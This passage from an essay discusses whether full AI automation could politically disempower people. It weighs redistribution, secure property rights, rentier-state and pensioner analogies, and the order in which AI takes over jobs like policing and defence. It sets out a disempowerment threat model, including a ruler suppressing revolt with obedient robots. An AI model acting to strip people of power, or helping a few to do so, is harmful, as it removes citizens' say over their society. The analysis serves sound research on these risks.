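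The economist Brian Albrecht found it hard to separate the questions that this argument mixes together. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) lists several of them, such as how easily machines replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The distinction between keeping people alive and keeping them equal matters more for disempowerment. Keeping them alive would be far easier. Natural resources earn about 5% of world income, so a tax on land and minerals alone could more than pay for the $40,000 in the earlier example. But people who received 5% of output between them would have little influence over how the other 95% was used.

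### Property and votes without bargaining power

Both economic replies assume secure property rights and a government that responds to its people. Shares and land support their owners only while somebody enforces their claims, and a basic income lasts only while the state is willing to pay it. Thezvi complains in *Dos Capital* that economists' arguments about AI often depend on assumptions they have not stated or even noticed. This assumption is usually easy to grant, because the people who use these models live in countries where courts work and governments lose elections. Safety researchers doubt that it would still hold under full automation. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital would not protect people from disempowerment.

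Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard, and because many people find inherited wealth less fair than earned income. But they also describe a reason to think democracy would not last. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to masses of workers who could organise. Ben Garfinkel has argued that if AI takes that power away, workers may lose political power too. A ruler with an army of obedient robots could also put down a revolt without popular support.

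Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, so people whom the economy doesn't need might still be able to do enough damage to demand a say. They suggest that societies could deliberately find a substitute for the power that work once gave people, just as people started going to the gym when work stopped keeping them fit. This is the weakest part of their essay, because the ability to do serious damage, for example with engineered viruses, is itself one of the dangers of advanced AI, and a state with better AI than its citizens could probably take that ability away.

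Evidence from existing states is limited. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states. A government that gets its money from oil does not have to bargain with taxpayers, and many such governments are undemocratic. This fits the theory, but Kulveit and colleagues do not test it statistically. Political scientists also disagree about the extent to which oil is the cause, since many of these countries had autocratic rulers before they found it. Norway was an established democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. Its government saved much of the revenue in a public fund, but it still relies on its people's work and taxes.

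The Gulf monarchies suggest that people can be rich without having political power. Qatar's citizens are among the richest people in the world, but they cannot vote out their ruler. If AI made people's work unnecessary, they might also live comfortably with no say in how their society develops. They might have even less power than citizens of oil states, where rulers still need human soldiers and police, who can change sides.

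Pensioners are better evidence for the economists. They do no paid work, live on savings and transfers, and still have considerable influence because they vote. Property rights and pension promises have survived many changes of government, and may rest on more than the threat of a strike. However, the taxpayers, judges and police officers who honour pensioners' claims have an interest in doing so, because most of them expect to grow old themselves. After full automation, the claims of people who no longer work could depend on machines without that interest, and on the few people who control them.

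The order in which AI takes over jobs may therefore matter more than how many it takes over. If AI replaced bookkeepers but judges, soldiers and legislators were still people, the institutions that protect property and votes would still need human consent. Restrepo, however, expects AI to take over the work that growth requires, which he calls bottlenecks, and he lists decision-making, policing and national security as possible examples. A country that reserved this work for people might grow more slowly than its rivals, and its government might abandon the rule if it expected to lose a war to an automated army.
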